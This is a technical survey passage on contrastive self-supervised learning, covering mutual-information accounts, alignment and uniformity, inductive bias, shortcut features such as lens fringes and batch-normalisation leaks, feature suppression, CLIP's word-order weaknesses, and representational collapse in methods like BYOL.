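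The same failures appeared in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The agent does not control the fruit, so an encoder trained on inverse information need not record where the fruit is, and agents that used such an encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. One action sets the gripper, so its present state does not help predict its later state. The representation learned from state-only information predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as guessing would. Adding randomly coloured circles to the background made the insufficient objectives fall further behind.

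Better estimation would not fix those two objectives. Forward information also has a drawback, because its encoder has to keep everything that is predictable, whether or not it matters to any task.

Sufficiency in this sense only requires the information to be present. A PNG file would be sufficient, and so would the invertible encoder that Tschannen and colleagues deliberately trained to perform badly. An encoder can therefore maximise mutual information and still fail, either because it has dropped some information, such as the state of the gripper, or because it holds the information in a form that later tasks can't easily use.

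### Other explanations of why the methods work

Contrastive methods do produce good representations, so something other than the amount of information must account for much of their success. Tschannen and colleagues propose metric learning, an older field in which a network learns distances that are small between similar things and large between different ones. Rewriting the InfoNCE loss shows the connection:

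$$L_K=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq 1}e^{f(x,y_j)-f(x,y_1)}\Big)\right].$$

The loss depends only on how much better the true partner $y_1$ scores than each wrong candidate. If the critic is an inner product and both views go through the same encoder, this is a loss that Kihyuk Sohn proposed for metric learning in 2016. In metric learning, a simple critic is not a defect, because later tasks will use it as their distance. Metric-learning researchers also expect results to depend on the choice of wrong candidates. This fits the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, where candidates from the same speaker worked better than independent ones. However, metric learning does not explain why distances learned from crops of photographs should suit tasks that were not specified in advance.

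Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the geometry that the loss produces. Most contrastive methods scale every vector to length one, so that all of them lie on a sphere. Alignment means that two views of one input lie close together, and uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. For views $x$ and $x'$ of one input and an unrelated input $z$, a common version of the two measures is

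$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2},$$

where lower is better for both. Wang and Isola prove that, as the number of wrong candidates grows, the contrastive loss (less a constant that depends on that number) approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one of them, and perfect uniformity, where it is possible, minimises the other.

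The difference from mutual information is clearest if one writes the latter as

$$I(f(x);f(x'))=H(f(x))-H(f(x)\mid f(x')),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Uniformity resembles the first term, since vectors that spread widely have high entropy. But the second term is small whenever one vector determines the other, even if the two are at opposite ends of the sphere. Alignment demands that they be close. An invertible scrambling that leaves mutual information untouched can ruin alignment.

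If this account is right, training on the two measures directly should work as well as the contrastive loss, and on images it did. The best encoder trained only on alignment and uniformity reached 74.60% accuracy on a hundred classes of ImageNet, against 72.80% for the best one trained on the contrastive loss. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the figures were 81.15% and 80.46%, and on the full ImageNet they were nearly equal. Wang and Isola also continued training an encoder that they had first trained with a poor setting. Its accuracy fell when they improved only one of the measures and rose when they improved both. On text, however, the contrastive loss did better. Encoders trained with it on sentences from books reached 77.51% accuracy at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, against 73.76% for those trained on the two measures.

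Ryu and colleagues offer a third account, based on the ratio $r$, which can be pictured as a table with a row and a column for every possible view. When the critic is an inner product of two vectors, training has to approximate this table, or its logarithm, with only a few hundred numbers per view, so views with similar rows tend to get similar vectors. Ryu and colleagues call this approximation factorising the pointwise dependence, and they think it matters more than an accurate estimate of the mutual information. This would also explain why flexible critics did badly on the half-images, since a critic that can represent the table by itself does not force the encoder to organise its vectors.

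All three accounts are about what a low loss means. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that no account of this kind can be complete. An inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture or training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. In the paper's main example, each input is a list of numbers that are all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends only on the first few. A view keeps those few and shrinks the rest by a random factor. This seems an ideal choice of views, because it changes only the numbers that don't affect the label.

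| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A good encoder that minimises the loss | 4.939 | 100% |
| A bad encoder that minimises the loss | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two encoders share the lowest loss in the table, but one of them performs no better than chance. The linear encoder has the highest loss and performs almost perfectly.

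Their proof shows how the bad encoder can exist. The augmentation shrinks numbers without changing their signs, so every view reveals exactly which input it came from. An encoder can therefore give all the views of one input the vectors that a good encoder gives the views of another. Views of one input are still as close together as before, and the vectors as a whole cover the same places, so the loss is no higher. But inputs of the same class are no longer neighbours, so a linear classifier can barely separate the classes. If the good encoder was perfectly aligned, the shuffled one has the same alignment and uniformity, so those measures can't distinguish the two encoders either.

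Earlier theories of contrastive learning assumed that views of different photographs often coincide. If they did, the artificial example would have little relevance to real data. Saunshi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 photographs a view came from, using the crops and colour changes of SimCLR. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. Real views can therefore be matched to their photographs nearly as well as in the artificial example, so bad encoders with a low loss should exist for them too. The researchers found some by modifying the training procedure.

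Normal training seldom finds encoders that combine a low loss with poor accuracy, apparently because of the architecture. Saunshi and colleagues trained three quite different architectures with SimCLR's full set of alterations and got similar accuracy at a similar loss, but without random cropping the results diverged. They also added a few pixels to each photograph, which identified it and survived into every view. Two of the architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, then reached a much lower loss than the third, a convolutional network, but their accuracy was close to chance. This is an extreme case of feature suppression, in which an encoder uses some informative features and discards others. The convolutional network ignored the extra pixels and did well. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because the researchers measured the losses on new images. Experiments on news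 articles gave similar results. An encoder that ignores word order identified the topic about 90% of the time, while more powerful networks did worse with some kinds of view.

For linear encoders, Saunshi and colleagues proved that, in a version of their example, the error on the later task is at most a constant times the gap between the encoder's loss and the lowest loss any linear encoder can reach. A lower loss therefore guarantees a better representation there, but only compared with other linear encoders. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend the idea to other encoders of limited capacity. They show that when data fall into far more clusters than the representation has dimensions, as is usual, such an encoder recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Neither theory yet predicts how well a large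 modern network will do on a given task.

The four accounts are compatible. Metric learning, alignment and uniformity, and factorisation describe what the loss rewards, while inductive bias concerns which encoder training finds among the many that achieve a low loss.

### The case for the information view

Defenders of the information view can point out that the half-image experiments showed only that mutual information is not enough. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Blaas and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Entropy and Reconstruction in Multi-View Self-Supervised Learning*, make this reply. They also note that methods built on bounds of mutual information remain among the best, and they regard the findings of Tschannen and colleagues as a reason to study those bounds more closely. They use an old one:

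$$I(Z_1;Z_2)\ \ge\ H(Z_2)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(Z_2\mid Z_1)\right].$$

The first term is the entropy of one view's vector. The second measures how well that vector can be reconstructed from the other view's, using a model $q$ that the designer chooses. The entropy term rewards spreading the vectors out, and the second term rewards alignment if $q$ gives a higher probability to nearby vectors. Wang and Isola proposed alignment and uniformity as an alternative to the information view, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that these two measures are a special case of the bound. They also replaced the usual losses of SimCLR, BYOL and DINO with the bound, although BYOL and DINO don't use negatives. Performance stayed similar, and training became less sensitive to small batches.

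This answers the complaint that mutual information ignores geometry, because the geometry enters through $q$. The critics can fairly respond that $q$ is part of the bound and not of mutual information, so the credit still goes to the form of the estimator. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues concede that SimCLR does not strictly maximise InfoNCE, because its wrong candidates include both views of every other photograph, and those two views are not independent of each other.

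*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence for the defence. It applies the same kind of bound to VICReg, which rewards agreement between views and penalises coordinates that are constant or correlated. A deterministic network can have infinite mutual information with a continuous input, so the paper treats each image as the centre of a narrow distribution of possible images, which makes the mutual information finite. VICReg's agreement term then corresponds to the reconstruction part of the bound, and its penalties are a crude substitute for the entropy.

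If that is right, a better estimate of the entropy should improve the representation. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested two replacement entropy estimators in VICReg on three sets of small images. Both improved its accuracy in every test, by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy rose from 89.3% to about 90.3%. Adding the same estimators to BYOL raised its accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

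These gains from better estimation count against the claim that estimation never matters. But a different entropy term also changes how the vectors spread out, so an advocate of uniformity could have predicted the same improvement. Across methods, higher entropy did not go with higher accuracy. Of SimCLR, BYOL and VICReg on CIFAR-10, SimCLR had the lowest entropy but the highest accuracy, by less than a percentage point. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger datasets.

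The most ambitious defence dates from October 2025. Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, try to derive most of the well-known methods from one formula, the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated pairs}}\left[e^{T}\right],$$

where $T$ is the critic. One can raise the bound by updating a single encoder for both views, as SimCLR, VICReg and Barlow Twins do. Or one can hold the encoder of one view fixed while updating the other, which is roughly what BYOL and SimSiam do. Engineers had introduced that freezing step, and much else in these methods, because it worked.

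Barlow Twins shows how such a derivation goes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between coordinate $i$ of one view's vector and coordinate $j$ of the other's. Take the inner product as the critic, approximate the logarithm by the mean and variance of $T$, and assume that every coordinate averages zero. After a few more approximations, the negative of the bound becomes

$$-\sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2,$$

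up to a weighting between the terms. This is very nearly the Barlow Twins loss, which pushes matching coordinates towards perfect correlation and all others towards none. BYOL and SimSiam fit less neatly because their losses have no term for unrelated pairs. Sabby and colleagues argue that an extra part of those networks, the predictor, does the job of the missing term. In their experiments, encoders collapsed when they removed that term, and adding a predictor prevented the collapse.

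They also tracked three estimates of mutual information while training eight methods on CIFAR-10, and all three tended to rise for every method. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the critic was cosine similarity. Cosine similarity lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the Donsker–Varadhan estimate cannot exceed 2 nats, however much information the views share. A rise in such an estimate shows that matching views are becoming more similar than unrelated ones, which every rival account also predicts. Sabby and colleagues themselves treat the estimates as rough trends.

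Sabby and colleagues also found that higher estimated mutual information did not always mean a more useful representation. Among the four methods that alternate between encoders, a minimal version trained directly on the bound had the highest estimated mutual information on all three measures but the lowest probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 88.6% against 91.3% for BYOL. They conclude that maximising mutual information is necessary to prevent collapse but not sufficient for the best representation. Some information is certainly necessary, because an encoder that gives every input the same vector shares no information between views. But a good representation need not keep as much as possible, since the encoders of the half-digits became more useful while they damped the noise that both halves shared.

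## When an encoder solves the task with the wrong features

The camera-only encoder at the nature reserve matched crops by a tint that each lens left on its pictures. One of the first self-supervised networks for photographs did something similar. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a network to tell which of eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. They expected the task to require knowledge of objects, since someone who recognises a cat's ear in one patch and its chin in the other knows which belongs on top.

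### Leaks in early pretext tasks

Doersch and colleagues foresaw that a line or texture running from one patch into the next would reveal the patches' relative position. They therefore left a gap of half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. These precautions were not enough, as they still found some patches with similar vectors that showed quite different things but came from the same part of their respective photographs.

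The cause was chromatic aberration, in which a lens bends light of different colours by different amounts. In some cameras this makes the green part of the picture slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving green and magenta fringes that vary with distance and direction from the centre. The encoder can use these fringes to work out where each patch was in the frame, and from the two positions it can solve the task without recognising anything.

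To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the tenth of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always answering "the centre". They tried two remedies, shifting green and magenta towards grey and replacing two of the three colour channels in each patch with noise. Shifting the colours raised the error to 0.321, so it weakened the cue but did not fully remove it. Pretraining with either remedy improved object detection. The version with noise scored 46.3 on a standard test, against 39.8 for the same network without pretraining and 54.2 for a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels.

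A year later, *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) described another shortcut, in a task where the network reorders the shuffled tiles of a photograph. Neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast, which can help the network place them. The remedy was to give every tile the same average and spread of pixel values.

### A leak through batch normalisation

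These leaks were in the photographs, but a later one was in a common network component called batch normalisation. For each feature the network calculates, batch normalisation subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the spread. The result for one photograph therefore depends on the others in its batch. If we ignore the spread, a value of 5 becomes 2 in a batch with an average of 3, and 1 in a batch with an average of 4.

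He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, ran into this problem with MoCo, a contrastive method that takes its wrong candidates from a queue of vectors from earlier batches. They divided each batch of 256 photographs among eight processors, and each processor normalised its own 32. Both views of a photograph went through the same processor with the same 31 others, so the normalisation affected both vectors in similar ways. The wrong candidates came from other batches and lacked this similarity, so a network could find the right candidate by recognising the group it belonged to.

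Accuracy on the pretext task quickly rose above 99.9%, but accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours soon began to fall. He and colleagues solved the problem by shuffling the second views before dividing them among the processors and restoring the order afterwards, so that the two views of a photograph no longer shared a group. They inferred the mechanism and did not observe it directly, but the inference fits both the success of this fix and the fact that the problem never occurred in a variant of the method where the two vectors always came from different batches.

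Hénaff and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, suspected the same kind of leak when batch normalisation harmed their large networks. The networks had to predict the vector of one patch from those of other patches. They were supposed to process each patch separately, but the batch averages connected the patches. Switching to layer normalisation, which uses only the values within a single input, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 percentage points. Removing colour channels at random, as Doersch and colleagues had done, added another 3 points.

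The leak also occurred with speech. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that batch normalisation carried information between past and future parts of a recording, which made the prediction task trivial and training unstable. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists several remedies then in use. For example, SimCLR and BYOL calculate the averages across all processors, so that every photograph in the batch is normalised in the same way.

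Nobody wants an encoder to record lens position or batch membership, so engineers can remove such cues without losing anything. Deciding what to do is harder when some later task needs the easy feature.

### How an easy feature displaces a harder one

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) first systematically studied feature suppression in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. In one experiment they placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels, and enlarged the second from run to run. They trained encoders with SimCLR and used a linear probe to measure how well each could identify digits of the smaller size. Two of the rows below differ in temperature, a setting of the contrastive loss.

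| Training | Second digit 20 pixels wide | 50 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| None | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

When the second digit was 80 pixels wide, an encoder trained at the higher temperature identified the large digit more than 99% of the time but was hardly better than an untrained network at reading the small one. SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% when it was trained on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so a lack of room in the representation can't explain the poor result on the small digit.

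Chen and colleagues gave each picture extra channels containing only a random number, identical in both views. A few bits of this number were enough to damage the representation badly, and on CIFAR-10 the encoder ignored the picture altogether with fewer than 15 bits. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent this.

The ceiling on InfoNCE explains why so few bits are enough. A 15-bit number has 32,768 possible values, so the chance that any of a thousand wrong candidates has the same number as the true partner is only about 3%. If an encoder already uses the number, also using the picture can barely lower the loss. Chen and colleagues found that each additional bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the loss from levelling off, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion. The random bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns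 by reconstructing its input.

In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network ignored the pixels that identified each photograph. Convolutional networks failed here, probably because the random number filled every position of its channels, so even the smallest filter could detect it.

Chen and colleagues concede that their pictures are not very realistic, but ordinary photographs also provide an example. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and without random colour changes SimCLR learns much worse representations of objects. Altering the colours works because most object classes don't depend on them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, describe a case where this kind of remedy is unsuitable. On photographs of faces, contrastive encoders learned features that predicted ethnicity and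 did poorly on age and gender. Altering the pictures to hide the dominant attribute would make the encoder useless for classifying that attribute.

### Why a lower loss need not help

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that these failures can occur even when training reaches the lowest possible loss. They assume that a set of independent features determines each input. An encoder *suppresses* a feature if the vectors it produces have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and *distinguishes* the feature if inputs with different values never get the same vector. Their first proposition states that, under certain assumptions, some encoders that suppress a given feature and some that distinguish it both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss as the number of wrong candidates goes to infinity.

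Suppose, for example, that every picture shows an arrow on a coloured background. The arrow is equally likely to point in any compass direction, the background is equally likely to have any hue on the colour wheel, and the two features are independent. The two views of a picture share both features but differ in sharpness. The encoder maps each view to a point on a circle.

One encoder places each picture on the circle at the angle of its hue, and another places it at the angle of its arrow. With very many wrong candidates, the loss depends only on alignment and uniformity. Both encoders have perfect alignment, because two views of a picture always land on the same point, and perfect uniformity, because the pictures as a whole spread evenly around the circle. No encoder can have a lower loss than these two. But the hue encoder suppresses direction completely. Pictures of arrows pointing north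 come in every hue, so they cover the circle evenly, just as pictures of arrows pointing south do.

The general proof uses the same construction with any number of features. It assumes that each feature alone can fill the whole representation space. If the representation were a point on a sphere, the hue encoder would use only a circle on it. An encoder that also recorded direction could then spread its vectors more evenly and reach a lower loss.

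Li and colleagues consider representations with more dimensions than the encoder needs. Adding zeros to the vectors of the best encoder for a small number of dimensions changes neither the similarities between them nor the loss. They prove that, under a condition on the curvature of the loss, the result is either a local minimum or a saddle point of the larger problem. The lowest achievable loss also hardly falls beyond about 200 dimensions, so training gains little by leaving such a point. The proof doesn't show that training gets stuck, since the loss falls in some direction from a saddle point and training may find it. Li and colleagues add a second loss that trains the network to reconstruct the input from the representation, and they report better results on objects, poses and faces. Robinson and colleagues point out that this combination harmed some features while protecting others.

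Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders with many different settings and compared their losses with their errors on several tasks. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each have one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to predict colour better and shape and texture worse. The team trained another seven on STL-digits, which has copies of a handwritten digit laid over a photograph. A lower loss went with better recognition of the digit and worse recognition of the object in the photograph.

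Seven encoders is a small sample, and a correlation across settings does not prove that the lower loss caused the errors. But the results on the two sets of images agree, and both are consistent with Chen and colleagues' digit experiments. They also qualify Wang and Isola's finding that better alignment and uniformity go with higher accuracy. That relationship can hold for a task that relies on the features the encoder uses but not for another task on the same images.

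### Temperature and harder candidates

Engineers have some control over which features an encoder learns. The contrastive loss divides every similarity by the temperature $\tau$ before it takes the exponential. Let $v$ be the vector of the first view, $s_+$ its similarity to the partner's vector, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ its similarities to the vectors of the wrong candidates. Training then pushes candidate $j$ away from $v$ with a strength proportional to

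$$\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_m/\tau}}.$$

If two wrong candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first gets 2.2 times as strong a push as the second at a temperature of 0.5, and nearly 3,000 times as strong a push at 0.05. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the wrong candidates that the encoder separates least well from the partner. If the encoder records only hue, those candidates are the pictures of the same hue, and it has to record something else to separate them from the partner. Choosing similar wrong candidates, known as hard negatives, has much the same effect.

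On Trifeature, easy settings gave encoders that predicted colour well but shape and texture badly. Hard settings reversed this. Colour is easy in the sense that a linear probe can read it fairly well even from an untrained network. The digit experiment fits the same pattern, since the lower temperature preserved the small digit for longer. When the second digit was 60 pixels wide, accuracy on the small digit was 88.5% at a temperature of 0.05 and 24.9% at 0.2.

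The second proposition of Robinson and colleagues explains why colour got worse. Suppose all the wrong candidates have the same hue as the partner. The loss is then lowest if the vectors for pictures of that hue alone spread evenly over the whole circle. If this holds for every hue, the vectors have the same distribution whatever the hue, which is the definition of suppression. The best encoder therefore drops hue instead of keeping it alongside direction. At the reserve, taking all the wrong candidates from one camera would similarly tend to make the encoder discard the camera's identity, which matters only if somebody later needs it.

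Robinson and colleagues designed *implicit feature modification* to avoid this exchange. It leaves the pictures alone and changes their vectors, in the way that most increases the loss for a given size of change. Because $v$ has length one, the worst change is simply to move the partner's vector by $\varepsilon$ away from the direction of $v$ and every wrong candidate's vector by $\varepsilon$ towards it. This weakens whatever features the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. The loss becomes

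$$\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(s_i-s_+)/\tau}\Big),$$

which is the ordinary loss with each wrong candidate counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 1.5 times at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 times at 0.05. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so the original features still count.

On Trifeature, the method improved the prediction of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, a linear model explained 0.615 of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 0.566, but results for several other outcomes hardly changed. The method reduces suppression with almost no extra computation, but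 an engineer who knows which features matter can probably do more by choosing better views.

### Word order in image-text models

Contrastive training can also pair images with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for captions. It learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to match each image in a batch with its caption, and each caption with its image. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) extends the idea of feature suppression to such models, citing the observation that CLIP gives oddly similar vectors to some images with different meanings.

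*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP and three similar models represent how the things in a picture relate to each other. A bag of words is a text's words without their order. The paper's benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 cases. In some, a model has to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Others swap adjectives, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. Guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored about 60% on relations and 62% on adjectives. Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on adjectives but only 59% on relations.

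CLIP was somewhat sensitive to word order. It picked the original caption from five versions with the words in different orders 46% of the time on one set of photographs and 59% on another, compared with 20% for guessing.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and tested how well the models could find the caption for each of 5,000 images. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images with normal captions and for 34.1% with shuffled ones. BLIP fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, which is too many to call the loss marginal, as the paper does. Even so, most of CLIP's success on this task did not depend on word order.

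Their explanation is that the training task seldom needs word order. A batch may contain a caption about a horse eating grass and others about buses, weddings and soup, but it hardly ever contains one about grass eating a horse. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the match, so an encoder that also recorded which one eats the other would have only a slightly lower loss. The mechanism is the same as with Chen and colleagues' random numbers, except that the easy feature here is useful.

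If CLIP neglects word order because it can match images to captions without it, training it against wrong captions that use the same words should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued CLIP's training on COCO with such captions, made by swapping nouns, verbs or adjectives, and added similar images as further wrong candidates. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from 63%, and 71% on adjectives. Its accuracy at picking the original word order on COCO rose from 46% to 86%. It lost little accuracy on ordinary classification and retrieval.

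The results for individual relations are less encouraging. NegCLIP was right every time about "eating" and 99% of the time about "wearing", but those questions hardly require a picture, because only one order is plausible (horses eat grass, and people wear shirts). On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where either order is plausible, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. On "behind", its accuracy fell from 56% to 29%.

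### The dispute over the tests

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that this was a general weakness of such tests. They used two language models, one that scores plausibility and another that scores grammar, and had each choose the higher-scoring caption without access to the image. These text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine out of ten existing benchmark tasks, because the wrong captions had been generated by simple rules and many were absurd or ungrammatical.

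Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible but wrong captions for their own benchmark, also called SugarCrepe. People then removed those that fit the image. Finally, the researchers selected examples so that the true caption sounded better than the wrong one only about half the time. The blind models now scored 50%. NegCLIP's advantage also shrank, as the figures for captions with swapped words show.

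| | Wrong captions made by rules | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with further training on ordinary captions | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| CLIP with further training on swapped captions | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% |

NegCLIP's extra training was meant to remove one shortcut, but its rule-generated captions introduced another. Most of the apparent improvement came from learning to spot odd captions.

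All 17 CLIP models still did badly on the better test when the wrong caption swapped two objects or two adjectives, which leaves the bag of words unchanged. They scored between 50% and 75%, while people scored 99% or 100%. The best models came close to human accuracy when the wrong caption instead named a new object, which a bag of words is enough to detect.

Some evidence favours ordinary training. Across the 17 models, higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher accuracy on every part of SugarCrepe. But OpenAI's smallest and largest models both scored 61.8% on swapped objects, so size alone did not solve the problem.

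### Results from 2026

*CompoSET* (2026) reports scores for older CLIP models on ten benchmarks. In Winoground, one of the hardest, a model sees two images and two captions that use the same words, and must choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Guessing would score 16.7%, but a small CLIP model scored 7.5% and a much larger one 10.5%. On a test about swapped colours, the score rose from 8.7% with the small model to 32.0% with the larger one. On What's Up, another of the ten, it fell from 2.2% to 0.5%.

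We should expect scores below chance from a model that nearly ignores how words combine. If it slightly prefers one of the two captions for reasons unrelated to the images, it will choose that caption for both images and fail every time. Winoground also includes cases that require common sense or unusual knowledge, so it does not test word order alone. All of these models encode images and captions separately, so their scores are a poor guide to current multimodal language models, which process an image and a question together.

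*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that further training improved CLIP by 21.9 points on ARO's word-order tests and 14.4 on its relation tests, but by an average of 8.3 on SugarCrepe. The gain is still larger on ARO, the older benchmark, though the gap is narrower than NegCLIP's. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) aims for the same compositional ability without specially made wrong captions.

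The encoders may also hold more information than the scores suggest. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) cites a paper from the same year, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. According to that paper, each encoder on its own records which adjective belongs to which noun, but this information is lost when an image is compared with a caption. If so, the problem would lie less in what the encoders learned than in the simple similarity score that connects them.

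*BindCLIP* (2026) offers some support for this, because it leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and replaces only how their outputs are compared. Matching each word to the image patch it fits best made results on SugarCrepe worse. This kind of matching can detect that something in the picture is red and that something is a car, but not that the car is red. A method that instead assigns words to regions jointly, so that they can't all be matched to the same region without a penalty, gained 3.39 points on captions with a changed relation, where the simpler matching lost 4.07.

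## Objectives that a constant output can satisfy

The simplest joint-embedding objective requires only that two views of an input get the same vector. An encoder can satisfy it by giving every picture the same vector, although it then can't tell pictures apart even by hue.

Suppose the training set consists of one photograph of a fox and one of a hare, and the encoder turns each crop into a single number. The loss is the average squared difference between the numbers for two crops of the same photograph.

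| Encoder | Fox crops | Hare crops | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the animals apart | 1.0 and 0.8 | −1.0 and −0.8 | 0.04 |
| The same, with outputs halved | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.5 and −0.4 | 0.01 |
| Ignores its input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The sign of the first encoder's output identifies the animal, but the encoder that ignores its input has the lowest possible loss. Training would easily reach it, because shrinking the outputs always lowers the loss. More photographs would not help, since a constant encoder has zero loss on any number of them.

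### Complete and dimensional collapse

Collapse is complete when the encoder gives every input the same vector. In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ between inputs but vary in fewer directions than they have dimensions. For example, if an encoder outputs two numbers and the second always equals the first, all its vectors lie on a line.

Negatives prevent complete collapse, because a network that gives every candidate the same vector can do no better than chance at picking the match. They do not always prevent dimensional collapse, even though they push vectors apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and measured how its 128-number output vectors varied over new photographs. The vectors did not vary at all in some directions.

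They derived two causes for linear networks. In a network with one layer, the weights $W$ change during training according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1),$$

where $\Sigma_0$ describes how inputs differ from each other and $\Sigma_1$ how two views of one input differ. If the difference between the two matrices stays fixed, the weights shrink exponentially in any direction where views differ more than inputs do. For example, if the random colour changes are larger than the natural differences in colour between photographs, the network stops responding to colour. This is arguably what the engineers asked for when they chose those changes.

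The other cause operates even when the views are similar. In a two-layer network, the strength of each direction is the product of one factor from each layer. If the two factors are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its cube, so a factor that starts ten times smaller initially grows a thousand times more slowly. The strong directions therefore outgrow the weak ones, even though no one judged the weak ones to be unimportant.

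Engineers protect the encoder from collapse with a projector, a small network between the encoder and the loss that they discard after training. Jing and colleagues measured a linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 66.5% with a two-layer projector, 61.1% with a linear projector and 51.5% with none. Without a projector, the encoder's representation underwent dimensional collapse. Balestriero and colleagues describe collapse in the vectors after the projector but not in those before it. The loss is therefore computed on different vectors from the ones people use later, and those vectors can be more collapsed. The theory does not fully explain why a non-linear projector protects the encoder.

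### Training that avoids the useless optimum

BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives, and a constant encoder achieves their lowest possible loss. BYOL grew out of an experiment in which Grill, Strub and colleagues (*Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, 2020) trained one network to predict the output of another whose weights were random and fixed. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 1.4% accuracy with the random network's representation and 18.8% with the trained network's. If predicting a poor representation yields a better one, the better one might serve as the next target.

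BYOL does this continuously. An online network processes one view, and a target network processes the other. A small extra network, the predictor, then tries to turn the online network's output $z$ into the target network's output $z'$. The loss is

$$2-2\cos\big(q(z),z'\big),$$

where $q$ is the predictor. Training changes only the online network and the predictor to reduce this loss, treating $z'$ as a constant. This treatment is called stop-gradient. The target's weights $\xi$ follow the online weights $\theta$ as a slow average, $\xi\leftarrow\tau\xi+(1-\tau)\theta$, with $\tau$ close to 1.

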